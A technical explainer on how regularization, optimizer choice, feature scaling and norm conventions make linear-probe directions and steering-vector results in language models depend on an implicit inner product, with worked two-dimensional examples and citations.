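# How regularization and norm conventions make probe and steering results depend on an inner product

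## Probes, steering vectors and the inner product between them

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a neural network's internal state and returns a score for some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a running network's internal state to change its output. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, use both mainly on large language models. They also use probes for steering, by training a probe to detect a property and then adding the probe's weights to the model's internal state to induce that property.

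Converting between a probe and a steering vector depends on an inner product, the rule that assigns lengths and angles to vectors. So do some less obvious steps in training probes and reporting steering results, such as penalizing large weights, requiring unit length or fixing the steering strength. Computing a probe's score and adding a steering vector require no lengths or angles. For the steps that do, researchers usually default to the Euclidean inner product, so the direction they find or the apparent power of an intervention may depend on the coordinates that describe the model's state.

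### Activations, probes and steering vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. At a given layer and token, the model computes a vector h in R^d, the activation. In Llama-2-7B (2023), d is 4096. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes a linear projection of this sum as its input and adds a linear projection of its result back to the sum. Most probes and steering vectors apply to the residual stream, and steering adds a vector to it just as each layer does.

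To train a probe, a researcher needs activations with labels. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, for instance, give three models true and false answers to the questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness, together with positive and negative Yelp reviews, and record the activation at the last token of each text. A logistic probe models the probability of the positive label as

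P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z}).

Training chooses the weights w and the bias b that make the observed labels most likely. The score w·h + b is the natural logarithm of the odds of the positive label. A score of 0 therefore means even odds, and each one-unit increase multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

Additive steering replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, and the remaining layers run on the result. A common choice for v is the mean difference Δμ, the average activation of one class minus that of the other. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) computes v this way for five traits, such as formality and politeness, using 50 pairs of prompts for each. One prompt in each pair elicits the trait strongly and the other weakly,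 and the steering vector is the average of the 50 differences in activation.

The mean difference can also serve as a probe. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took Δμ, the vector from the mean activation of false statements to that of true ones, as a candidate direction for truth in the LLaMA-2 models. To classify further statements from the same distribution, they replaced Δμ with Σ^{-1}Δμ, where Σ is the within-class covariance, the matrix that describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. This is the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant analysis. For two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, no linear classifier does better, because the quadratic terms cancel in the log of the ratio of the two densities, leaving a linear function of h with weights Σ^{-1}Δμ. Multiplying by Σ^{-1} lowers the weight on features that vary widely within a class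 and raises it on features that barely vary.

### Functionals and displacements

A probe and a steering vector for the same layer each have d entries, and code stores them in the same kind of array, but they are different mathematical objects. The probe's w is a linear functional, which maps an activation to a number. The steering vector v is a displacement, either the difference between two activations or a vector added to an activation.

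For comparison, on a weather map the displacement from one town to another is measured in kilometres and the temperature gradient in degrees per kilometre. Because their units differ, adding them would be meaningless. Switching from kilometres to metres multiplies the numbers in the displacement by 1000 and divides those in the gradient by 1000, so their product, the temperature difference between the towns, doesn't change.

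Activations carry no units, but the same pair of rules holds for any invertible linear change of coordinates h' = Ah. Such changes are routine: a researcher who divides every feature by its standard deviation before fitting a probe has applied one, with a diagonal A. For a displacement v = h₂ − h₁ the new coordinates follow at once:

v' = Ah₂ − Ah₁ = Av.

For the probe, the requirement is that every activation keep its score. So w'·Ah must equal w·h for all h. Moving A to the other side of the product gives (A^T w')·h = w·h, hence A^T w' = w and

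w' = A^{-T}w,

where A^{-T} is the inverse of the transpose. The bias stays the same. If the change also includes a shift, h' = Ah + t, the shift cancels in every displacement and the probe absorbs it by setting b' = b − w'·t.

Adding v to an activation changes the score by w·v. In the new coordinates the change is w'·v' = w^T A^{-1}Av = w·v, so it depends only on the probe and the displacement. The squared length of v' is v·A^T A v, which equals the squared length of v for every v only if A^T A = I, that is, if A is a rotation or a reflection. The cosine between w and v is w·v divided by both lengths, so it generally changes too, unless A is a rotation or reflection times an overall scale factor. For a pure rotation, A^{-T} equals A, so probes and displacements transform the same way, which may be why the distinction is easy to overlook.

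Researchers cannot avoid the distinction between functionals and displacements when they move directions from one model to another. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fit two affine maps between the residual streams of a small and a large model, one in each direction, and train them to approximately invert each other. They use these maps to transfer a sparse autoencoder, a network that decomposes activations into many features, each with a vector of encoder weights that detects it and a decoder vector that represents it in the activation. The encoder weights are functionals, so they are transferred using the map from the large model to the small one, while the decoder vectors are displacements and go through the map from small to large. They also transferred a probe in this way from a 70-million-parameter model to a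 160-million-parameter model, where it came close to the accuracy of a probe trained there directly. Sadeghi and Becker apply the same two rules to models from different families and include an orthogonal map as a control, since both rules give the same vector under such a map.

### A two-dimensional example

In a two-dimensional example, two classes of activations have mean difference Δμ = (2, 1) and within-class covariance Σ = diag(4, 0.25). Within each class, the first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5. The discriminant direction is w = Σ^{-1}Δμ = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). Although the class means differ more along the first feature, the probe puts eight times as much weight on the second because it varies much less within each class.

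Now let A = diag(1, 4), which multiplies the second feature by 4 and leaves the first unchanged. Both features then have a standard deviation of 2. The mean difference becomes AΔμ, the covariance becomes AΣA^T, and the probe becomes A^{-T}w.

| | Original coordinates | After h' = Ah |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference Δμ | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Within-class covariance Σ | diag(4, 0.25) | diag(4, 4) |
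| Discriminant direction w | (0.5, 4) | (0.5, 1) |
| Length of Δμ | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Length of w | 4.03 | 1.12 |
| Score change w·Δμ | 5 | 5 |
| Cosine between w and Δμ | 0.555 | 1 |

Recomputing the discriminant direction from the rescaled data gives the same (0.5, 1), since (AΣA^T)^{-1}AΔμ = A^{-T}Σ^{-1}Δμ. A method is called equivariant if, as here, its output in new coordinates is the old output correctly transformed. The mean difference is also equivariant, so both columns describe the same probe and the same displacement. Adding Δμ raises the log-odds by 5 in either column. For Gaussian classes of equal frequency, this is the change from the mean of the negative class, where the probe assigns a probability of 0.08, to the mean of the positive class, where it assigns 0.92. However, the angle between the two arrays is 56 degrees in one column and zero in the other.

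A lemma in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains why the cosine is 1 after the rescaling. The mean difference Δμ and the discriminant direction are parallel exactly when Δμ is an eigenvector of Σ, and the rescaling makes Σ a multiple of the identity, for which every nonzero vector is an eigenvector. The lemma also shows that the cosine is at least the reciprocal of the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of Σ to the smallest. Before the rescaling, that ratio is 16, so the bound is 0.06. This bound is loose, since the smallest cosine that any mean difference could produce with this Σ is 8/17, or 0.47.

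Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, report that the variance of activations in a small four-layer transformer differs by more than eight orders of magnitude between some directions. When variances differ this much, a probe and a steering vector can be nearly perpendicular in the model's own coordinates and still be parallel after a rescaling.

### Turning a functional into a displacement

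Steering with a probe requires turning w into a displacement. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that, in two or more dimensions, no rule can do this from w alone and give matching answers in all coordinate systems. To see why in the plane, suppose f is such a rule, so that f(A^{-T}w) = A f(w) for every invertible A, and take w = (1, 0). If A has first row (1, 0) and second row (k, c), where c is not zero, then A^{-T}w = w, so A f(w) = f(w). But A sends a displacement (p, q) to (p, kp + cq), and only the zero vector is unchanged for every choice of k and c, so f(w) would have to be zero. In one dimension, f(w) = 1/w works.

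An inner product u·Mv, where M is a positive definite matrix, converts between displacements and probes. It pairs each displacement v with the functional whose weights are Mv, and each probe w with the displacement M^{-1}w. Among all displacements u that raise the probe's score by a given amount, the one with the smallest u·Mu is a multiple of M^{-1}w. When a change of coordinates sends each displacement v to Av, M becomes A^{-T}MA^{-1} so that lengths stay the same. The displacement computed from the probe in the new coordinates is then AM^{-1}w, which is the original displacement multiplied by A.

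Code that adds w itself to an activation uses M = I. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call this Euclidean steering and describe it as the standard approach. They object that it contains a type mismatch, since w is an operator on activations and should not be added to them unless the geometry is Euclidean. A recent example is *DynaSteer*, a method for steering a model's reasoning introduced in *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), which uses the discriminant direction Σ^{-1}Δμ as its steering vector. The choice M = I can also be implicit in a standard routine. Emneby and colleagues convert probe weights into edits with a pseudoinverse, which for a single target gives the edit w/||w||² per unit of score, the shortest one in Euclidean length.

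In the example, adding w in the original coordinates moves the activation by (0.5, 4). After the rescaling, the same line of code adds (0.5, 1), which in the original coordinates is a move of (0.5, 0.25), a quarter of Δμ. So a researcher who standardises the features and one who does not will steer the model in directions 56 degrees apart, even though they use the same probe and the same code. The directions differ because each researcher sets M to the identity in their own coordinates, and these are different inner products. The identity after the rescaling corresponds to M = A^T A = diag(1, 16) before it.

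With M = Σ^{-1}, the displacement is Σw = ΣΣ^{-1}Δμ = Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker derive nearly the same result using the covariance of all activations, both classes together, in place of Σ. Multiplying w by this covariance also gives a multiple of Δμ, which is 2.25Δμ in the example with equally frequent classes. For a discriminant probe, choosing whether to steer with Σ^{-1}Δμ or Δμ therefore means choosing between two inner products.

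*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) argues that training singles out no inner product, and proposes a "causal" one under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. The later work on softmax geometry replaces Euclidean distance with a measure of change in the model's predictions. The 2023 paper also distinguishes the claim that a probe can measure a concept from the claim that a steering vector can change it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction, and finds that a substantial share of the literature assumes linear representation chiefly to justify tools such as probes and steering vectors.

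Euclidean steering can still work. Adding a positive multiple of w always raises the probe's own score, because w·w is positive. Adding a positive multiple of M^{-1}w does too, because w·M^{-1}w is positive for every admissible M, so a higher score is not evidence for one inner product over another. The displacements differ in their other effects, which depend on the rest of the model.

Taking the cosine between a probe and a steering vector depends less on the metric than adding the probe's weights to the activations does. Yao and colleagues point out that the cosine does not change when all activations are rescaled uniformly, but the relative effect of the addition does. If every activation doubles, the probe's weights halve, so adding them shifts the activations a quarter as far relative to their size. They cite Bhalla and colleagues (2024), who do both, and attribute the habit to "identification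 by storage format".

An inner product can affect results well before anyone adds a probe to an activation. If the training loss includes an L2 penalty λ||w||², the penalty favours different probes in different coordinates, because the length of w depends on the coordinates. A search under a norm, for instance for the unit vector that has the largest effect on a model's output, also depends on the inner product, because the metric determines which vectors have unit length. Computing the mean difference requires no metric, but researchers use one to set the steering strength if they scale that difference to length one before multiplying by α or, like Sadeghi and Becker, make the push proportional to the length of the activation.

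## What an unregularized logistic probe determines

Logistic regression without a penalty involves no lengths or angles, so the choice of coordinates does not affect the probe when the training loss has a unique finite minimizer. Current language models are wide enough that a dataset of several thousand examples can be too small for such a minimizer to exist. The probe's direction then depends on the optimizer, and through it on a norm.

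### A loss that depends only on scores

With labels y_i equal to 1 or −1, the logistic loss over the training activations is

L(w, b) = ∑_i log(1 + exp(−y_i(w·h_i + b))).

The weights w enter this sum only through the scores w·h_i + b. After a coordinate change h' = Ah, the probe A^{-T}w gives every activation the score that w gave it before, so

L'(A^{-T}w, b) = L(w, b) for every w and b.

The map from w to A^{-T}w is one-to-one, so it pairs each probe in the old coordinates with a probe in the new coordinates that has the same loss. If (w*, b*) is the only minimizer of L, then (A^{-T}w*, b*) is the only minimizer of L', so the fit is equivariant. These two probes give any new activation the same score, so the predictions do not depend on the coordinates. As the amount of data from the two Gaussian classes in the earlier example grows, the fit approaches the discriminant direction in both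 coordinate systems.

Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020) use this property in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* to reduce correlated features to independent ones with unit variance. They find that when the number of features is a fixed fraction of the number of examples, the fit overestimates the size of the true weights by a factor that depends on that fraction and the strength of the signal, but not on the covariance of the features.

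The same argument covers any loss that is a function of the scores. For squared error, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, derive a formula for the minimum loss that depends on the activations only through the trace of Σ_T^†Σ_B, where Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, Σ_T is the covariance of all activations and † marks the pseudoinverse. Invertible linear maps don't change this trace, so Xu and Liu conclude that two networks whose activations differ by such a map have the same probing loss on any task. They state this result for a loss that may include a penalty on the weights, but it holds only if the penalty is zero, since the size of the weights depends on the coordinates.

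### When no finite minimizer exists

Suppose some probe separates the training data, so that y_i(w·h_i + b) is positive for every example. Multiplying w and b by a constant greater than 1 lowers every term of the loss, and the loss tends to zero as the constant grows. No finite probe reaches zero, because every term is always positive, so the loss has no minimizer.

In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) credit Albert and Anderson with showing that a finite minimizer exists if and only if the classes overlap. Classes overlap when every nonzero choice of (w, b) puts at least one example strictly on the correct side and at least one strictly on the wrong side. Overlap also makes the minimizer unique, because any change in (w, b) then changes at least one score, and the loss is strictly convex in the scores. An invertible map takes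 separating hyperplanes to separating hyperplanes, so the choice of coordinates doesn't affect whether a minimizer exists.

The classes do not overlap in a dataset of at most d + 1 activations if the activations are affinely independent, meaning that none of them lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. The equations w·h_i + b = y_i then have a solution for any labels y_i, and that solution separates the classes. In Llama-2-7B, where d is 4096, a probe can therefore fit 4,097 such activations perfectly even if the labels are random.

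Separation usually persists well beyond d + 1 examples. Candès and Sur assume Gaussian features with any non-singular covariance and labels that follow a logistic model, and let d and n grow together so that d/n approaches a constant κ. They prove that there is a sharp threshold for κ. Above it, the probability that a finite minimizer exists tends to 0, and below it the probability tends to 1. The threshold is

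h(β₀, γ₀) = min over t₀, t₁ of E[(t₀Y + t₁V − Z)₊²].

Here β₀ is the true intercept and γ₀ is the standard deviation of the true log-odds. Y is a label drawn with log-odds β₀ + γ₀X for a standard normal X, V is the product YX, Z is an independent standard normal variable, and (x)₊ is the larger of x and 0. With no signal and balanced classes, β₀ and γ₀ are zero and t₀Y + t₁V − Z is symmetric about zero. So the expectation is half the second moment, (t₀² + t₁² + 1)/2, which is smallest, at 1/2, when t₀ = t₁ = 0. This agrees with Cover's earlier result for random labels. For a probe with d = 4096, the boundary is at 2d = 8,192 examples.

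A signal or an imbalance between the classes lowers the threshold, so a probe needs more data before a minimizer exists:

| Labels | Threshold for d/n | Examples at the boundary, d = 4096 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced | 0.5 | 8,192 |
| Random, 90% in one class | 0.255 | about 16,060 |
| Balanced, log-odds with standard deviation 5 | about 0.185 | about 22,100 |

The last row comes from evaluating the formula numerically. At that signal strength, even the true weights would classify only about 89% of examples correctly, but with 20,000 examples, some other weights would almost certainly classify them all correctly. As the signal grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero. The probe's loss is therefore least likely to have a finite minimizer when the activations encode the concept very clearly.

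The change from separable to overlapping data is abrupt. Candès and Sur show that it happens within a band of κ whose width is of order 1/√n. At 8,192 examples this is about 0.011, or roughly 180 examples on either side of the boundary. They also simulated 50 datasets of 4,000 examples for each setting and used a linear program to test whether each dataset was separable. With 90% of labels in one class, every dataset had a minimizer when κ was below 0.24 and none did when κ was above 0.28.

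These counts are only a guide, because real activations are not Gaussian. Very unequal variances do not affect them, though, since the theorem allows any non-singular covariance. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) gives a similar result without taking a limit: the data are separable with high probability when n is well below B times d, where B is the signal strength. In most of that range the true weights do not separate the data, and the weights that do separate it do so by chance, because d is large. A researcher can check whether a particular dataset overlaps by running the linear program on it.

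### The direction that gradient descent finds

On separable data the weights grow without limit during training, but their direction can still converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that it does for a probe through the origin, from any starting point and with any sufficiently small fixed step size. The limit is the Euclidean maximum-margin direction, which is the direction of the solution to

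minimize ||w||² subject to y_i w·h_i ≥ 1 for every i.

Once the weights are large, an example classified correctly with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^{-m}. The examples with the smallest margins therefore come to dominate the gradient, and w approaches a non-negative combination of their activations (with signs flipped for negative examples), which is the optimality condition for the maximum-margin problem.

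Neither the loss nor the data contains the norm ||w||, which enters through the update rule. The negative gradient of the loss is ∑_i c_i y_i h_i with positive coefficients c_i. This is a combination of activations, so a linear coordinate change multiplies it by A, as it does a displacement. Gradient descent adds it to w, which is a functional. The mismatch is the same as in Euclidean steering, with the roles reversed. A step in the new coordinates is

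w' → w' + ηA ∑_i c_i y_i h_i,

where η is the step size. Multiplying by A^T carries it back to the original coordinates:

w → w + ηA^T A ∑_i c_i y_i h_i.

So gradient descent after the coordinate change is equivalent to gradient descent before it with every step multiplied by A^T A. Its limit minimizes w·(A^T A)^{-1}w instead of ||w||².

The two-dimensional example shows the effect with two training points, (2, 1) with a positive label and (−2, −1) with a negative one. Both constraints reduce to w·(2, 1) ≥ 1, and the shortest solution is (0.4, 0.2), in the direction (2, 1). After rescaling by A = diag(1, 4), the points are (2, 4) and (−2, −4), and the shortest solution is (0.1, 0.2). Multiplying by A^T to return to the original coordinates gives (0.1, 0.8), in the direction (2, 16). Both probes score the training points 1 and −1, but they score the test point (−1, 1) differently, at −0.2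 and 0.7, so they predict different classes for it. An intercept would make no difference because the two training points are symmetric about the origin.

The direction (2, 16) is also the direction of the discriminant probe (0.5, 4). So a researcher who rescaled the features would have used two examples to find the best classifier for the two Gaussian classes, although those examples contain no information about the variance within each class. That information came from A, which gives both features the same within-class standard deviation.

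The maximum-margin direction can depend on feature scaling even when the data span the whole space. Soudry and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a dataset whose closest points to the boundary are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) in one class and their negatives in the other. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 1). If we keep only these four points, multiply the second feature by 20, and convert the new solution back to the original coordinates, the direction becomes (1.5, 200), nearly 45 degrees away from (1, 1).

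The position of the origin can also matter. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent minimizes ||w||² + b² if the intercept b is the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1, as it is in much code. Subtracting the mean activation before training changes b, so it may also change the direction of w.

### Other optimizers and other norms

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, generalize the result to steepest descent, in which each step lowers the loss as fast as possible relative to its length in a chosen norm. For the exponential loss, which has the same tail as the logistic loss, they prove that steepest descent attains the largest margin in that norm. Gradient descent is the case of the L2 norm. With the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, the method is coordinate descent, which changes one weight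 at a time. With the L∞ norm, the largest absolute weight, each step changes all the weights with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. On the two training points, these methods find the following directions:

| Norm of w | Fitted in the original coordinates | Class of (−1, 1) | Fitted after A, carried back | Class of (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (2, 1) | negative | (2, 16) | positive |
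| L1 | (1, 0) | negative | (0, 1) | positive |
| L∞ | (1, 1) | on the boundary | (1, 4) | positive |

No inner product produces the L1 or L∞ norm, so the convention that an optimizer brings in is sometimes a norm without angles.

Many researchers train probes with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step by a running average of its past squared gradients. Soudry and colleagues trained a probe with Adam on their dataset after multiplying the second feature by 20. After two million passes through the data, the probe had not converged to the L2 maximum-margin direction, whereas gradient descent behaved as the theory predicts. Later analyses found that Adam favours the L∞ margin when every step uses the whole dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that when each step uses a single example, Adam converges to the L2 maximum-margin direction on some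 datasets, and in general approximates the maximum-margin direction in a norm that depends on the data. *Watch Your Step* (2026) reports that the learning-rate schedule also matters. For AdaGrad, a related optimizer that sums squared gradients instead of averaging them, Gunasekar and colleagues prove that the sums stay bounded, so the direction always depends on the starting point and the step size.

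A small constant in an optimizer's code can change the norm in which it favours a large margin. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) studies Muon, an optimizer for weight matrices that replaces each gradient with an approximately orthogonal matrix. The idealized version favours the margin in the spectral norm, the largest singular value. The practical version divides the gradient by its norm plus a constant, 10^{-7} by default, then applies five rounds of a polynomial approximation. Late in training the gradient is much smaller than the constant, so the update becomes nearly proportional to the gradient, and the practical version converges to the same direction as gradient descent. For a probe with a single weight vector, the spectral and Frobenius norms both equal the Euclidean length, so the difference affects only probes with several outputs. Adam contains a similar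 constant, and *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) analyses both its L2 and its L∞ margins with that constant held fixed.

### Stopping early

In practice, training often stops long before the direction converges. Soudry and colleagues show that on almost all separable datasets, the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps. The loss falls faster, as 1/t, and soon looks negligible.

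Stopping when the validation loss starts to rise, a common practice, ends training even earlier. As the weights grow, each remaining mistake on held-out data adds more to the loss, so the validation loss can rise while accuracy improves. In an image classifier that Soudry and colleagues trained without regularization, the validation loss rose from 0.52 after 50 epochs to 1.18 after 4,000, while the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

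Early stopping can make the probe depend on the coordinates even when the classes overlap and a unique minimizer exists. Starting from w = 0 with balanced classes, every example has a predicted probability of 1/2, so the first step is proportional to ∑_i y_i h_i, which is a multiple of the mean difference Δμ. In the example with plenty of Gaussian data, gradient descent in the original coordinates starts along (2, 1) and must turn 56 degrees to reach the direction of the minimizer (0.5, 4). After the rescaling, the first step is along (2, 4), which corresponds to (2, 16) in the original coordinates and already has the direction of the minimizer. If the class means are symmetric about the origin, later steps keep that direction. Two researchers who use these different coordinates and stop after ten steps get different probes, and would get the same one only if they both trained to convergence.

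Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, explain that gradient descent on a linear model converges first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. A solution reached by early stopping therefore depends on the scale of the inputs, but rotating them has no effect. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) compares the path of gradient descent with the path of solutions under an L2 penalty of varying strength. For smooth convex losses, the weights on the two paths differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. Early stopping therefore roughly approximates an L2 penalty, but the 45-degree bound still allows the two methods to produce quite different probes.

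Newton's method avoids the dependence on coordinates. It multiplies the gradient g by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives H, which for the logistic loss is a weighted sum of the matrices h_i h_i^T. Under h' = Ah, g becomes Ag and H becomes AHA^T, so the step H^{-1}g becomes (AHA^T)^{-1}Ag = A^{-T}H^{-1}g, which is how a linear functional transforms. Every step is therefore equivariant, even if training stops early. But H is invertible only if the training activations span the space.

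### Why a small training set cannot determine a probe

This limitation applies to every rule that treats all coordinate systems alike. Suppose a rule takes n labelled activations h_i in R^d and returns the weights w of a probe through the origin. The rule is fully equivariant if, for every invertible A, replacing every h_i with Ah_i changes its output from w to A^{-T}w. If the activations do not span R^d, a fully equivariant rule must return w = 0.

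To prove this, take a nonzero vector a that is orthogonal to every training activation, and let A = I + ua^T for some vector u. This matrix is invertible whenever a·u ≠ −1. It leaves the training data unchanged, since

Ah_i = h_i + u(a·h_i) = h_i.

The input is the same, so the rule returns the same w. But equivariance requires the output to be A^{-T}w, so A^T w = w. Expanding A^T w gives w + a(u·w) = w, hence u·w = 0. This must hold for every sufficiently short u, and these vectors point in all directions, so w = 0.

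In the example, the training points (2, 1) and (−2, −1) lie on a line, and a = (1, −2) is orthogonal to it. The map A keeps the line fixed but sends the test point (−1, 1) to (−1, 1) − 3u, which can be any point off the line, depending on u. A fully equivariant rule would have to give all of those points the same score. A probe through the origin gives opposite scores to two of them, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so the shared score must be zero.

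The same difficulty arises for a probe with an intercept if the activations all lie in a hyperplane a·h = c and the rule is also equivariant under shifts, because the map h → h + u(a·h − c) leaves the data unchanged. Such a rule needs at least d + 1 affinely independent examples to return nonzero weights, which is 4,097 for Llama-2-7B.

This argument does not apply to steering vectors. A displacement v must satisfy Av = v, or u(a·v) = 0, and every v in the span of the training activations does. Venkatesh and Kurapath's 50 pairs of prompts therefore define a mean difference that all researchers would agree on, whatever their coordinates. In a model with thousands of dimensions, the same 100 activations cannot define a nonzero probe independently of the choice of coordinates.

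The discriminant direction Σ^{-1}Δμ is equivariant, but it requires an invertible covariance matrix. *Cellwise Outliers* (2026) states that any affine equivariant covariance estimate is singular when all the points lie in a lower-dimensional affine subspace. This is always the case when there are no more points than dimensions, so a dataset that small cannot determine an inner product on the whole space. Common remedies, such as taking a pseudoinverse or adding a multiple of the identity to the covariance, introduce the Euclidean inner product.

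An equivariant rule exists with just over d examples, but it may be a poor one. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) examines whitening, a coordinate change that makes the data's covariance the identity. For the models it covers, nd numbers contain everything about the training inputs that can affect test predictions, and whitening reduces this to (n − d)d numbers, which is none at n = d and half at n = 2d. So a researcher with 8,192 examples and d = 4096 would lose half of these numbers by making the rule independent of the coordinates.

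Kornblith and colleagues prove a parallel result for similarity indices, which score how alike two networks' activations are on the same n inputs. If applying an invertible linear map to one network's activations never changes the score, then the score is the same for any two sets of n linearly independent activations. Their proof extends each set to a basis of the whole space, and the invertible matrix that takes one basis to the other turns the first set of activations into the second. An index with this invariance is therefore uninformative whenever a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Both results hold because invertible maps are so flexible, which makes the index constant and forces the probe to be zero.

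Raghu and colleagues argued for invariance to every invertible map, because the next layer's weights can absorb such a map and leave the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is not invariant to these maps. They also observe that Euclidean distances between examples are similar across networks that start from different random weights, which suggests that these distances carry information. They propose an index, centered kernel alignment, that is invariant only to rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, and report that it reliably matches layers between such networks where the older invariant indices fail. This is good evidence that a network's own coordinates are better than arbitrary ones for comparing representations, but weaker evidence for using Euclidean margins in probing, because a direction with large variance may have nothing to do with the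 concept being probed.

A researcher with too few labelled examples to span the space must therefore choose a norm or obtain one from another source, such as unlabelled activations. Far more than d of these are easy to collect, and they transform along with the training data, so a rule that uses both can be equivariant without returning zero.

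## How an L2 penalty and feature scaling change the probe direction

Most researchers choose a norm by adding an L2 penalty λ||w||² to the training loss. If λ is positive, the intercept is unpenalized and the data contain both labels, logistic regression has exactly one finite minimizer, even when the classes do not overlap. The direction then does not depend on the optimizer if training converges. But the penalty measures w with an inner product, so the minimizer itself depends on the choice of coordinates, and longer training cannot remove that dependence.

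### The penalty as an inner product

Suppose a researcher applies the map h' = Ah and then penalizes the squared length of the new weights. Since w' = A^{-T}w,

||w'||² = w·A^{-1}A^{-T}w = w·(A^T A)^{-1}w.

Fitting with an ordinary L2 penalty after applying the map A is therefore the same as fitting in the original coordinates with the penalty λ w·M^{-1}w, where M = A^T A. M is the metric under which a displacement v has the length of Av. The penalty uses the inverse of M because w is a functional. If the map stretches a feature, a probe needs less weight on that feature to give the same scores, so the penalty for using it is smaller.

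In the two-dimensional example, A = diag(1, 4) gives M = diag(1, 16). Before rescaling, the discriminant probe (0.5, 4) has squared length 16.25, and the mean difference (2, 1), used as a probe, has squared length 5. After rescaling, the squared lengths are 1.25 for the discriminant probe and 4.06 for the mean difference. The L2 penalty is therefore smaller for the mean difference before rescaling and smaller for the discriminant probe after it.

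In *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020) work out which linear maps of the inputs leave a learner's predictions unchanged. Without a penalty, they can guarantee this for every invertible map, but with an L2 penalty, only for orthogonal maps (rotations and reflections). With an L1 penalty, the guarantee fails for most orthogonal maps too, though it still holds for reordering the features. Yao and colleagues reach the same conclusion about probes with an L2 penalty.

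An experiment by Brugiapaglia and colleagues shows that a learner can use information carried by the inner products between inputs. They trained neural networks to accept two-letter words with matching letters, using the 24 words from AA to XX and 48 non-matching words, and then tested them on words such as YY and YZ. If the letter codes are mutually orthogonal, swapping the codes of Y and Z is an orthogonal map. If the training words contain neither letter, the swap also leaves the data unchanged, so a learner that is invariant to orthogonal maps must rate YY and YZ equally. The networks did fail to tell such words apart when the codes were orthogonal. When each code had three active bits out of 26, so that different letters could share bits, the networks rated YY and ZZ somewhat higher than YZ and ZY. The experiment used the Adam optimizer, which the theorem does not cover, so it illustrates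 the argument without strictly testing it.

### From ridge regression to a family of probes

Ridge regression fits the labels by least squares with an L2 penalty, and its solution has a closed form. With labels y_i equal to 1 or −1, it minimizes

(1/n) ∑_i (y_i − w·h_i − b)² + λ w·M^{-1}w.

For any given w, the best intercept makes the residuals average to zero, which removes the means of the activations and labels from the problem. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero then gives

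(Σ_T + λM^{-1})w = cov(h, y),

where Σ_T is again the covariance of all activations. If a fraction π of the examples is positive, cov(h, y) = 2π(1 − π)Δμ and Σ_T = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμ^T. Substituting both and moving the last term to the right gives

(Σ + λM^{-1})w = π(1 − π)(2 − w·Δμ)Δμ.

The factor in front of Δμ is a positive number, because w·Δμ stays below 2 at the solution. It affects the length of w but not its direction. Up to length, ridge regression therefore returns

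w_λ = (Σ + λM^{-1})^{-1}Δμ.

At λ = 0, w_λ is the discriminant direction for any M. As λ grows, Σ becomes negligible and w_λ approaches λ^{-1}MΔμ, where MΔμ is the functional that M assigns to the mean difference. For M = I, this functional is Δμ, so using the mean difference as a probe gives the same direction as a ridge probe with an extremely strong Euclidean penalty.

With M = I, the effect of λ is easiest to see along the eigenvectors of Σ. If v_k is an eigenvector of unit length and e_k is the within-class variance along it, then

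v_k·w_λ = (v_k·Δμ)/(e_k + λ).

The penalty multiplies the discriminant direction's component along v_k by e_k/(e_k + λ). When the variance e_k is far above λ, this factor is close to 1 and the probe keeps nearly the same weight as the discriminant. When e_k is far below λ, the component is nearly (v_k·Δμ)/λ, so the probe weights these directions in nearly the same proportions as the mean difference. λ is therefore a rough variance threshold, below which low variance no longer adds extra weight. For another M, the same formula holds in coordinates where M is the identity.

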